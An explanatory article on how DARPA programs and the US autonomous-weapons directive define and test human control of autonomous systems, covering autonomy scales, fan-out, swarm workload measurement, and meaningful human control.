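# How defense research programs have defined and tested assurance and human control of autonomous systems

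## What is human control of a machine, and how does a defense research program test it?

Human control of an autonomous system is people's ability to direct, understand, limit and stop what the machine does. Autonomy is a machine's ability to choose and carry out actions toward a goal without step-by-step human direction. Armed forces have used machines with some autonomy for decades. Since 1980 the US Navy has deployed the Phalanx, a ship's gun that in its automatic mode engages incoming missiles by itself. As software that learns from data makes more of the choices, the agencies that fund the research, chiefly the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), have tried to turn the promise that people stay in control into tests that a system can pass or fail.

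Suppose an operator at a ground station supervises a reconnaissance drone. She tells it to photograph a bridge, and its software picks the route. Halfway there, the drone turns east, away from the route she expected. Whether she controls it depends on what "control" means. It could mean that she approved the route before take-off, that she understands why the drone turned, or that she could have predicted the turn. Prediction differs from understanding because someone who has watched a hundred flights can foresee a turn without knowing its cause. Control could also mean that she can interrupt the flight and have the drone obey in time, or that a commander or a court will hold her responsible if the drone hits a helicopter.

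An operator can easily have one of these without the others. She may have a stop button but not know when to press it, or be answerable for a drone that lost its radio link ten minutes ago. Each ability also needs its own test. A log file shows whether she approved the route. To test whether she can predict what the drone will do, an experimenter can freeze a simulation and ask her where it will go next. To test whether she can stop it, the experimenter has to time her, and should include the seconds she takes to notice that something is wrong. Answerability is a rule that an institution adopts, so flight tests can't measure it.

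### In, on and out of the loop

Military and legal writers usually describe control by where the person stands relative to "the loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a command before the step that matters. The IT Law Wiki defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as a robot that can select targets and deliver force only when a human orders it. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds while an operator watches and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the machine selects and acts without further intervention once someone has switched it on. In the drone's case, an operator in the loop clicks to accept each new route, one on the loop watches and can veto a route, and one out of the loop sees the photographs when the drone lands.

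Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" specify who may act and when, but not how well they do it. An operator who clicks "accept" forty times an hour without opening the map is still in the loop. An operator who can veto an action is on the loop whether they have two seconds to do so or two minutes.

Whether a human is in the loop depends on how a machine is used. A person normally controls the Phalanx directly and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a human can track. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the scholar Brian Cox on a system that can work with a human in, on or out of the loop, "depending on the preference of the operator". The answer also depends on what counts as the loop. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics and AI, gives the example of a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches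 the missile, which then flies to a set volume of sky, turns on its own radar and calculates the interception. A human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance to the target. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* distinguishes a "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, from a "firing loop".

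In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) argues against using phrases like "human in the loop" for weapons because they imply continuous oversight during combat, which even ordinary guided missiles do not get. The US directive on autonomous weapons, which his Pentagon office rewrote, requires human judgment over the use of force and never mentions a human in the loop.

The labels are still useful to engineers, because it is easy to check whether software waits for a signal. DARPA uses them this way in *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for research on software that decides which casualties to treat first. The agency wanted "human-off-the-loop" decisions and ruled out any approach that needs a person in or on the loop to make the difficult ones. The human control that remains is delegation, in which a person decides, before the casualties arrive, to let the machine decide in their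 place.

### The vocabulary of testing

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave as required. For the drone, the evidence would be flight records and proofs good enough that a safety officer lets it fly over a town. DARPA's own definitions vary in strictness. Neema (2017), in *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for the DARPA program of that name, defined assurance as "a positive declaration intended to give confidence", which does not require evidence. He defined an assurance case more strictly, as a chain of reasoning that establishes a claim from given evidence. DARPA's program page, *Assured Autonomy*, adds that engineers give assurance provisionally at the design stage, then monitor and update it as the machine and its surroundings change.

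Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, for example that the drone turns back fifty meters before the edge of its permitted area. Validation means checking that the specification is right for the use. Fifty meters may be too few in a strong wind, in which case a drone that meets the specification passes verification but fails validation. Test and evaluation is the military process of trying a system out, first during development and then under realistic conditions. For example, engineers fly the drone at a test range, and later ordinary soldiers fly it at night with a jammed radio.

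An operational measure is a quantity, obtained by a set procedure, that stands in for an abstract idea. For example, an operator's understanding of a drone could be measured by the share of its next ten turns that she predicts correctly. Construct validity is the degree to which such a measure captures the idea it is named after. Most of the difficulty in testing human control is in establishing this validity. In an air combat program, DARPA (2023) put sensors in the cockpits of two-seat L-29 jets to record pilots' bodily responses, as clues to how far they trusted the AI doing the dogfighting. But a pilot's heart might race because of a steep turn rather than distrust.

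Researchers can partly check construct validity by comparing one measure with another. The triage program relies on an alignment score, notionally between 0 and 1, for how closely an algorithm's decisions resemble those of trusted medical staff. DARPA wanted the score to stand in for people's trust, so it initially planned to correlate the score with answers to a trust questionnaire, aiming for a coefficient of 0.3 in the first phase and 0.5 in the second, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This check is limited because a score could meet the higher target and still often disagree with what people report, and because the questionnaire is itself only a stand-in for trust.

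### How a DARPA program runs

DARPA was founded in 1958. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it has about 100 program managers and no laboratories. It pays others to do the research, and in fiscal year 2020 about 62% of the money went to industry and 18% to universities. DARPA reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026.

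A DARPA program begins with one manager's idea. Managers usually stay three to five years, so they are in a hurry. Before the director approves a program, the manager has to answer eight questions from George Heilmeier, who was director in the 1970s. For the last question in DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*, the manager has to describe the "mid-term and final 'exams' to check for success". A manager who wants to study trust or understanding therefore has to say early on what number they will use to measure it.

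After approval, the manager publishes a call, or broad agency announcement, that sets out the goal, the measures and the schedule. The call divides the work into technical areas, and companies and universities bid for one or more of them. Ranka, who served as a manager from 2008 to 2013, writes in *DARPA—Enabling Technical Innovation* that work starts about six months after approval, though the stages he lists add up to closer to eight.

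The winning teams, called performers, often compete within an area, each using a different method. For the triage program, DARPA (2023) hired Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology to characterize how people make decisions, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms, and CACI to run the evaluation.

The targets get harder with each phase. In a table that Neema's briefing marks as illustrative, the computing load of the safety monitors falls from 50% to 30% to 10% of the system's normal use over three phases. The number of physical trials needed for assurance falls to a tenth, a hundredth and then a thousandth of the current 10,000 to 100,000. The main target in the triage call concerns behavior. In the first phase, triage professionals should prefer to delegate to the aligned algorithm over a plain one 60% of the time. These figures are working goals, and the document gives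 the second-phase target as 85% in its table but 80% in its text. DARPA planned to decide about 21 months into the triage program which teams would continue.

Programs differ in who does the measuring. In the triage program, DARPA barred the evaluator from also building what it tests. For explainable AI, the government supplied the evaluator and took no bids for the role. The assured autonomy program was looser. The teams that provided the test vehicles also checked the other teams' assurance by experiment, but could not hold contracts for the assurance tools. These arrangements keep performers from evaluating their own work. They don't prevent a badly chosen measure, because the manager who wants the program to succeed also chooses the measures, and Ranka notes that the measures may change during a program.

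The last step is transition, or hand-over to an armed service or a company. Defense Media Network says it has "no fixed formula". In the triage call, it is a twelve-month third phase that depends on funding and a government partner's interest. Ranka estimates that only five or ten percent of programs meet their goals and pass to users. DARPA does not count the rest as failures if the manager understood the problem and set good measures.

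### The call for explainable AI

On August 11, 2016, the program manager David Gunning briefed possible bidders on a program to make machine-learning systems explain themselves. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), start from questions a user might ask such a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?". In one of the two test problems, which is close to the case of the drone operator, a simulated drone learns to fly missions and explains its behavior in a review afterwards, and the operator decides which future tasks to delegate to it. In the other, an analyst sifts through recommendations that software draws from large stores of images and data.

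Gunning expected eight to twelve teams to build explainable systems, at $800,000 to $2 million a year each, and one team to work on the psychology of explanation. DARPA's formal call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set a first phase of 18 months, in which teams would work on problems of their own choosing, and a second of 30 months, in which they would work on common problems defined by the evaluator. In each test, the team trains its system on the problem and adds an interface that presents explanations. A user then does a related task with the system's help. The evaluator scores both the system's accuracy and the effect of the explanations, then repeats the exercise with existing machine-learning methods and a basic interface. This baseline is needed to show what the new work added. Because the new system differs from the baseline in both its model and its interface,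 the evaluator also needs the separate score for accuracy.

For the explanations Gunning listed five kinds of measure:

- user satisfaction, from ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is;
- the user's mental model, an internal picture of how the system works, which the evaluator probes by asking what the system will do next and how the user would intervene;
- performance on the task;
- trust, in the sense of appropriate future use;
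- correctability, whether the user can find and fix the system's errors, marked "extra credit".

The list covers two of the drone operator's abilities well, understanding and prediction, but omits approval and answerability. It covers interruption only with a question about how she would intervene, which she could answer correctly in a debriefing room without ever having stopped a drone in flight. The agency thought correction was beyond most machine learning of the time.

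The choice of test user also matters. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) specified someone with average expertise in the task and none in AI. For cheaper, roughly monthly checks, it suggested paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Their understanding of an explanation may differ a good deal from a professional drone pilot's.

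### The programs in order

The earliest entries below evaluate the machine. Explainable AI, Air Combat Evolution and the triage program mainly measure how people respond to it, and the latest program, on ethics, evaluates the machine again. Explainable AI ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, a website about the program's tools. DARPA (2019) announced Air Combat Evolution, which set out to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" trust in combat autonomy, according to DARPA's *ACE*. DARPA (2022) announced the triage program, whose current page uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values* describes the ethics program, for which DARPA (2024) reported seven contracts.

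| Date | Program | Question | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Ten-level scale of automation (MIT) | How much of a decision does the computer take over? | A level from 1 to 10 |
| From 2003 | Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (led by the US standards institute NIST) | How autonomous is a vehicle on a given mission? | Difficulty of the mission and the surroundings; independence from people |
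| 2017–2021 | Explainable AI (DARPA) | Do explanations help users understand, trust and manage an AI system? | Ratings, predictions of the system's behavior, task performance |
| Briefing 2017 | Assured Autonomy (DARPA) | Can engineers give continual assurance of a machine that learns? | Size of system verified, monitoring load, number of trials needed |
| Announced 2019 | Air Combat Evolution (DARPA) | Will pilots trust an AI to fly a dogfight? | Pilots' physiological responses, among other signs of trust |
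| Announced 2022 | In the Moment (DARPA) | Do people delegate more readily to an algorithm that decides as they would? | Share of choices that favor the aligned algorithm |
| Contracts 2024 | Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (DARPA) | How ethically difficult is a military situation, and is a machine ready for it? | Benchmarks of difficulty and readiness |

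## Why did researchers stop measuring control by levels of autonomy?

One early way to measure human control was to rank a machine by how much of a decision it takes over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) drew up the best-known ranking in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They designed it for undersea work, in which an operator at the surface controls a vehicle or a mechanical arm far below. The US Navy wanted such arms to do more by themselves. The Naval Ocean Systems Center, which was building an arm for a free-swimming submersible, recorded that the Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work at MIT on how a person could supervise the arm.

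The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything except the execution, which is left to the computer. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it picks an action that the person may or may not carry out. At level 5 the computer acts once the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person its choice "in plenty of time to stop it" and goes ahead unless the person stops it. From level 7 up, the computer acts first and may report afterwards. It always reports at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

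Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop, and level 6 to a human on the loop. Above level 6, the scale is finer than the loop labels because it separates machines by what people learn after the machine has acted. It is as vague about time as the labels are, since "plenty" of time is not defined in seconds.

A single level of autonomy can describe how one decision is made, but most machines perform several functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a machine's work into four functions: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Designers rate each function on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and decide how far to automate it based on the likely effects on the operator's performance.

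Neither scheme accounts for how hard the job is. A robot that drives itself across an empty parking lot and one that drives itself through a crowded market could both score 10. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led a working group that tried to fix this with a framework called Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework Volume II* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out its three axes: the vehicle's independence from people, the complexity of its mission and the difficulty of its surroundings. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining several test results into one level, not a test itself. *Terminology for Specifying the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* (Huang, 2004) includes special definitions for a customer, the Army's Future Combat Systems program.

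The drone that photographs a bridge shows how the schemes disagree. It flies itself and points its own camera. When its software picks a new route, the operator sees it on her screen for ten seconds, and the drone takes it unless she vetoes it. She alone judges from the photographs whether the bridge is damaged. The scores below are rough judgments for the same drone on two days.

| Scheme | Bridge in open farmland | Bridge in a city, in gusty wind |
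|---|---|---|
| Ten-level scale (1978) | Route: 6. Damage assessment: 1 | Route: 6. Damage assessment: 1 |
| Four functions (2000) | Gathering: high. Analysis: low. Choice: fairly high. Action: high | The same |
| ALFUS | Independence: high. Mission: simple. Surroundings: easy | Independence: lower, because she vetoes more routes. Mission: simple. Surroundings: hard |

Only the ALFUS score changes with the scene. If engineers then add software that assesses the damage, the drone's analysis score rises sharply in the four-function model, but its route score stays at 6 on the ten-level scale. That scale has no rule for choosing between the 6 and the 1 as a single score for the whole drone. The drone's scores on all three schemes would be the same if the operator had paid no attention during those ten seconds.

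### The Defense Science Board's objections

By 2012 the armed services had spent a good deal of time and money defining autonomy and its levels. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed many of the studies the Pentagon had paid for. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), it advised the Defense Department to abandon levels.

The task force thought that the services had misread Sheridan. He had offered a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at a given moment of a mission, but they had treated it as a roadmap, on which a vehicle operates at one level and engineers work to move it up to the next. A machine carries out many functions at the same time, each with its own division of work between person and computer, so the bridge drone is at levels 6 and 1 at once. The division also changes between take-off and landing.

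The Defense Science Board task force also blamed the roadmaps for bad designs. Engineers who aim for a level build functions for the computer and neglect the screens and tools that would show an operator whether the mission is on track. The resulting machine is brittle, working well in expected conditions and failing in others, and the services then add staff to cover the gaps. The task force cited drone patrols as an example of hidden staffing costs. The services had expected to keep 20 in the air and then faced a demand for 85 around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. The example is weak evidence against levels in particular, because the task force also blamed the rush to get drones into combat before anyone had worked out how to use them.

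The report's last objection to levels of autonomy was that they feed a fear of machines beyond anyone's control. The report argues that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is, because people supervise every system to some degree. That is true if setting the software's limits in advance counts as supervision. But then a drone whose radio has failed is still supervised, and no test could show that human control was missing.

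In place of levels, the task force wanted designers to examine a system from three sides. They would look at who uses the autonomy, from the operator of one vehicle up to the mission commander, and at when in the mission it is used. They would also look at five trade-offs:

- the best results in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones;
- efficiency in following a plan against thoroughness in checking that it still holds;
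- central against distributed action;
- local against global views of the situation;
- short-term against long-term goals.

This helps designers more than a level does, but it gives testers nothing to measure. The report says that balancing the first trade-off would require "a formal measure of brittleness", but does not supply one. The Pentagon adopted the framework, at least on paper, and Bornstein (2015) repeated it to industry in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. By 2016, a new Defense Science Board study had emphasized building trust in autonomous systems and making them worthy of it.

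Defenders of levels can reasonably reply that the board objects mainly to giving a whole vehicle one level for a whole mission, which Parasuraman and colleagues had stopped doing twelve years earlier. They offered their model as "an objective basis" for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and a designer can score the four functions again for each phase of a mission. The board called for much the same thing, an explicit division of mental work between person and computer. Levels also stayed in official use outside the Pentagon. The Federal Aviation Administration included a table of them in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard.

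eVTOL News, an aviation trade publication, goes further than the board and argues that "autonomous" is binary, so that for any given task a machine either has supervision or does not. That view loses the difference between level 5, where the machine does nothing until the operator acts, and level 6, where it acts unless she objects. If she falls asleep, only the level 6 machine will act. Levels are useful for recording such differences in a design, but they don't measure control, because a designer can assign a level without watching anyone use the machine.

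### How many machines can one person supervise?

The board hoped that better autonomy would save staff by letting one person operate several vehicles. Robotics researchers already had a measure for this called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich define in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* as the number of robots that one person can effectively operate at once.

Their estimate needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time she needs to get it going again. The share of her time that one robot takes up is the interaction effort divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

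fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort

If a drone can fly for nine minutes unattended and then needs one minute of attention, it takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so she can run ten drones, a fan-out of ten. If engineers double the neglect time to eighteen minutes, fan-out rises to 19. It also rises to 19 if they instead improve the screen so that each interaction takes thirty seconds. A drone that she has to steer continuously has almost no neglect time and a fan-out of about one.

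Experimenters can also measure fan-out directly. They can add robots until the team's performance stops improving, which takes many trials. Or they can give the operator more robots than she can handle, count at intervals how many are working acceptably, and average the counts. Interaction effort is harder to observe because most of it is thinking, which an observer can't distinguish from daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore calculate it from measured fan-out. If a robot can be left alone for nine minutes and the operator can manage four robots, each must take three minutes of her time, since (9 + 3) / 3 = 4.

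The formula can overrate slow robots. A slower robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help, so its neglect time goes up even though it gets less done. The estimate is also too high for large teams, because the operator has to remember what each robot was doing, and interaction effort grows with the number of robots. An operator who distrusts a robot also steps in sooner, which shortens the measured neglect time.

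Fan-out has a more basic problem as a measure of control. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be closing quickly on its target and still be heading into a dead end. Similarly, a drone flying efficiently toward the wrong bridge counts as working well while its operator leaves it alone. She is productive because she can leave it alone for nine minutes, but she might not notice the mistake during that time.

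Fan-out calculations assume that the operator attends to robots one at a time, but in a swarm she can give one order to a whole group. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, reports that workload, the demand a job makes on a person's mind and body, can stay constant as a swarm grows if the operator has controls for commanding groups. Researchers turned to measuring workload when DARPA tried to put a hundred or more robots under one commander.

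### Workload in DARPA's OFFSET program

DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics program (OFFSET) aimed to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from a small launch zone (Brown, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). Two teams, led by Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, built complete swarms. A Navy center ran the program's field exercises about every six months, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). That paper aims to show that one operator can command more than 150 vehicles.

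The Raytheon team provides the fullest evidence on the commanders. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The team's swarm grew from at most 55 aircraft and 30 ground vehicles in the third exercise to at most 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 simulated vehicles in the last, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. In the main run of shifts there, a single commander supervised 81 to 93 real vehicles and at least 30 simulated ones. The largest swarm had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, with two commanders who each covered part of the mock town.

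The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in an upstairs room, out of sight of the swarm, and loaded a mission plan or chose a tactic, such as surveying a building. Software usually picked the vehicles. In an Oregon State University account, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. Other people in the field watched for safety, changed batteries and walked through the launch zone to revive aircraft that the simulated enemy had knocked out. The figure of "one human" therefore counts only the person giving orders to the robots, not everyone the swarm needed.

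To estimate workload, the team fitted the commander with a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table recorded noise. Neural networks turned thirty-second stretches of these signals into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speech load. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so visual load came from an existing computer model of a different task. The team added these estimates together, scaled the total from 0 to 100 and updated it every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate each kind of load from 1 to 7.

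Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, 377 (3.1%) indicated overload and none indicated underload. (The paper gives 3.2% for overload, apparently because it divides by the normal estimates alone.) Overload clustered on the day when DARPA brought distinguished visitors and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. During the 35 minutes when the visitors watched, 16.2% of the estimates indicated overload, compared with 4.7% during the rest of the shift. The longest unbroken period of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, on a windy day when the radio network kept failing.

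These figures are uncertain, so the 60-point threshold is only a rough marker of when a commander has too much to do. The networks were trained on a laboratory task in which one person supervised one aircraft, and the team had no model of the swarm task to check them against. The noise meter failed so often that the team filled most of the noise record with random values drawn from the range of the good readings. Stress also seems to have raised the scores. At the start of the visitors' shift, the commander rated physical load at 18 out of 100, but the estimate from the sensors was 61, although the commander was hardly moving.

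Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project since 2017, so the result shows what experts can do with their own tool. Adams and colleagues were also evaluating their own team's swarm, and Adams had led the development of the workload algorithm. Recognition was easy for the robots because DARPA marked enemies, bombs and civilians with printed tags. Adams and colleagues expect that a system making more recognition errors could increase the commander's workload. The exercise also can't isolate the effect of swarm size, because the weather and mission changed from shift to shift along with it. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines the effect of sudden changes in swarm size.

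Even a perfect measure of workload would not measure control, because a commander can have attention to spare without knowing what the robots are doing or being able to change it. During the last shift at Fort Campbell, the commanders lost contact with their vehicles at about 14:35 and had little to do, because they could not command anything. At 14:40 the commander wearing sensors had an estimated workload of 34, the lowest of the ten readings that the team compared with self-ratings in that shift. That commander's own ratings of workload and stress were also at or near their lowest.

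High workload doesn't necessarily mean a loss of control either. The visitors' day produced the most overload of any shift, but the commander thought afterwards that the swarm had performed well. On other occasions, strain and loss of control occurred together. One commander described giving orders when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." Very low workload is also a risk, because people with too little to do lose track of events. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) calls this the "out-of-the-loop" problem.

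The exercise's record of events does contain some evidence about control. On the windy day, the commander launched a mission at 13:31, and almost at once small quadcopters began to fall. The display was not updating, so the commander had to restore the link first and began ordering the quadcopters home at 13:37. For about six minutes, the commander could not recall aircraft that were visibly failing. The workload estimates rose during that time, but they don't measure how long the recall took or how many aircraft responded to it.

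## What does US policy require human judgment over weapons to mean?

Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomy in weapons. The Defense Department issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), mainly requires that designers let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 version used the same phrase. Neither version defines the phrase in its glossary or sets a time within which a person must be able to stop a weapon.

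The rest of the directive is more concrete. It classifies weapons by who picks the target, requires senior officials to approve some of them, and lists what testing must show. A tester could check most of that list, but passing every item might not show whether anyone had exercised judgment.

### Who picks the target

The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed machines, such as a drone that photographs a bridge. Suppose instead the drone carries a missile and its operator is looking for trucks to attack.

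The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that follows and fires on a truck the operator has marked on her screen is only semi-autonomous, even though it steers itself and times the shot. It is autonomous if she sends it into a valley to find trucks and hit them, even if she watches and can veto each strike. The directive calls a weapon supervised in this way "operator-supervised" and requires that she be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". When Sheridan and Verplank's scale is applied to the choice of target, the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous falls between levels 5 and 6.

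The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can also select a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole category, such as every tank of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a case that this rule does not settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If each drone then searches the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the brigade or the drones selected those targets. The directive has no rule that a tester could apply to settle the matter, such as one allowing a drone to hit only tanks that some sensor has tracked continuously since the brigade chose them.

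Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how people intend to use it. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final call on each target. By that account, the military uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A tester would therefore need the drone's operating procedures to classify it. Even an ordinary radar-guided air-to-air missile counts as semi-autonomous only if pilots' tactics maximize the chance that its radar will find only the aircraft they selected.

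The 2023 revision kept most of this scheme. It shortened "human operator" to "operator", which worried some readers, but it defines an operator as a person. It also set up a working group to support the reviewers and required weapons that use AI to be consistent with ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020.

### Approval without a human in the loop

The directive defines weapons that choose their own targets and sets out how officials may approve them. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often believe it does. Under the directive, nobody may develop or field an offensive, fully autonomous weapon without a senior review or a waiver. Just Security reads the text as meaning that the US military does not currently authorize any such weapon, which is a broader claim than the text supports.

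Human judgment may also come well before the strike. Reviewers must verify that the design allows it "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". A commander who chooses the valley, the hour and the kind of truck to target may therefore have exercised all the judgment before take-off. Of the abilities the drone operator might have, this covers approval and perhaps prediction, but not interruption.

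An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, when they check the design, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. The under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second, when they verify that the weapon, its interface and the training of its crews "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment.

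Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by hitting objects, such as incoming missiles, in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the same way, an exemption new in 2023;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

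The Phalanx gun fits the second kind. These weapons still have to meet the directive's rules on design and testing.

A weapon that has passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially". The directive does not define that word, so when engineers retrain a weapon's software on new data every few weeks, it is unclear how much change would require another review.

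The reviewers can also ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The text does not define urgency or set a time limit on a waiver. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version drops that restriction, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. A December 2024 defense bill would require yearly reports to Congress on approvals and deployments, according to DefenseScoop (2024).

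### What a tester could check

The table applies each of the directive's main requirements to the truck-hunting drone. The tests are illustrations, since the directive does not prescribe them.

| Requirement | A test the drone could fail | What the tester still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | Fly it against a team that jams its radio and disguises its trucks, and count departures from the expected behavior | How many departures are too many |
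| Completes an engagement within the time and area that the commander intends | Give it one valley and thirty minutes, and look for shots outside either limit | The limits, in writing, before the flight |
| Otherwise breaks off or asks the operator | Let the truck drive out of the valley during the attack | How soon it has to break off |
| Has an interface that trained operators readily understand | Freeze the mission and ask which actions are the operator's and which are the drone's | What score is a pass |
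| Has clear procedures for switching functions off | Create a fault and time the operator until the function stops | The longest acceptable delay |
| Allows appropriate levels of human judgment | None, until someone describes a level | Almost everything |

The directive leaves other people to set the numbers that the first five rows need. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and for "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. The under secretary and the Pentagon's chief AI officer must also write testable requirements for the 2020 ethical principles, one of which is that personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The directive therefore indirectly requires officials to write testable requirements for language very similar to the central phrase, at least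 for weapons that use AI.

Acceptable risk is also a matter of choice. The glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. That is reasonable for a weapon, but testing cannot establish whether a drone is safe enough until someone with authority has decided how many unintended engagements are acceptable for the mission.

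Even with every number filled in, the first five rows would mostly describe the machine and its controls. Suppose the drone stays in its valley, breaks off on time and stops within two seconds of the operator's command, but the commander who sent it had not looked at that morning's pictures, which showed refugees on the road in trucks. The drone would pass even though the commander's judgment was poor. To catch that, a test would have to examine what information the commander had, how old it was, and whether different pictures would have changed the decision.

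### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, has criticized the phrase since the directive's first version. It objects that the directive does not specify what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides.

The first half of that complaint is right, because the officials who conduct the senior review have to verify that a weapon meets a standard that the directive does not state. The second half is weaker. The officials who decide on weapons that go to senior review are named, though decisions on exempt weapons fall to the ordinary process for buying weapons, which is harder for outsiders to follow.

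American officials reply that they left the standard open on purpose because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. A person has no time to deliberate over each shot when a ship's gun is firing at a missile seconds from impact, but often does when a drone is targeting a parked truck. In a 2016 statement described by Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations argued that the right level depends on where a weapon operates.

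This is a good argument against setting one number for all weapons, but reviewers could still state a required level for each weapon. Speed limits vary from road to road, and drivers can be held to them because they are posted. For the truck-hunting drone, reviewers might require that a commander has seen an image of the valley less than ten minutes old before each launch, and that the drone returns if nobody renews the order within the hour. An inspector could then check the logs. The directive does not require reviewers to write down such a level, so two panels could approve similar drones on quite different terms and both be following the policy.

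### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. Just Security considers it as ambiguous as the American wording. That criticism is fair to the phrase alone, but *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, defines it more precisely by setting two conditions.

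The first condition, called tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would have held fire because of a school bus, the drone should hold fire for the same reason. Engineers can test this by changing one fact at a time. They could fly the drone at a truck, then at the same truck with a bus beside it, then at a truck with a red cross on its roof. The drone fails if a change that should affect its behavior does not. The test covers only the situations that engineers think to stage, and people first have to agree on whose reasons count. The operator may want the truck destroyed while her commander wants the road kept open.

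The second condition, tracing, requires that the machine's acts be traceable to at least one person in the chain from design to use who understands what the machine can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible. An examiner could test the first kind of understanding by asking each person who might qualify to predict the drone's behavior in twenty situations. The condition fails if they all do badly, as might happen if the programmer doesn't know the battlefield and the commander doesn't know the software. Responsibility is harder to test. An examiner can establish whether a person knows they are answerable, but whether anyone will hold them to account depends on commanders and courts.

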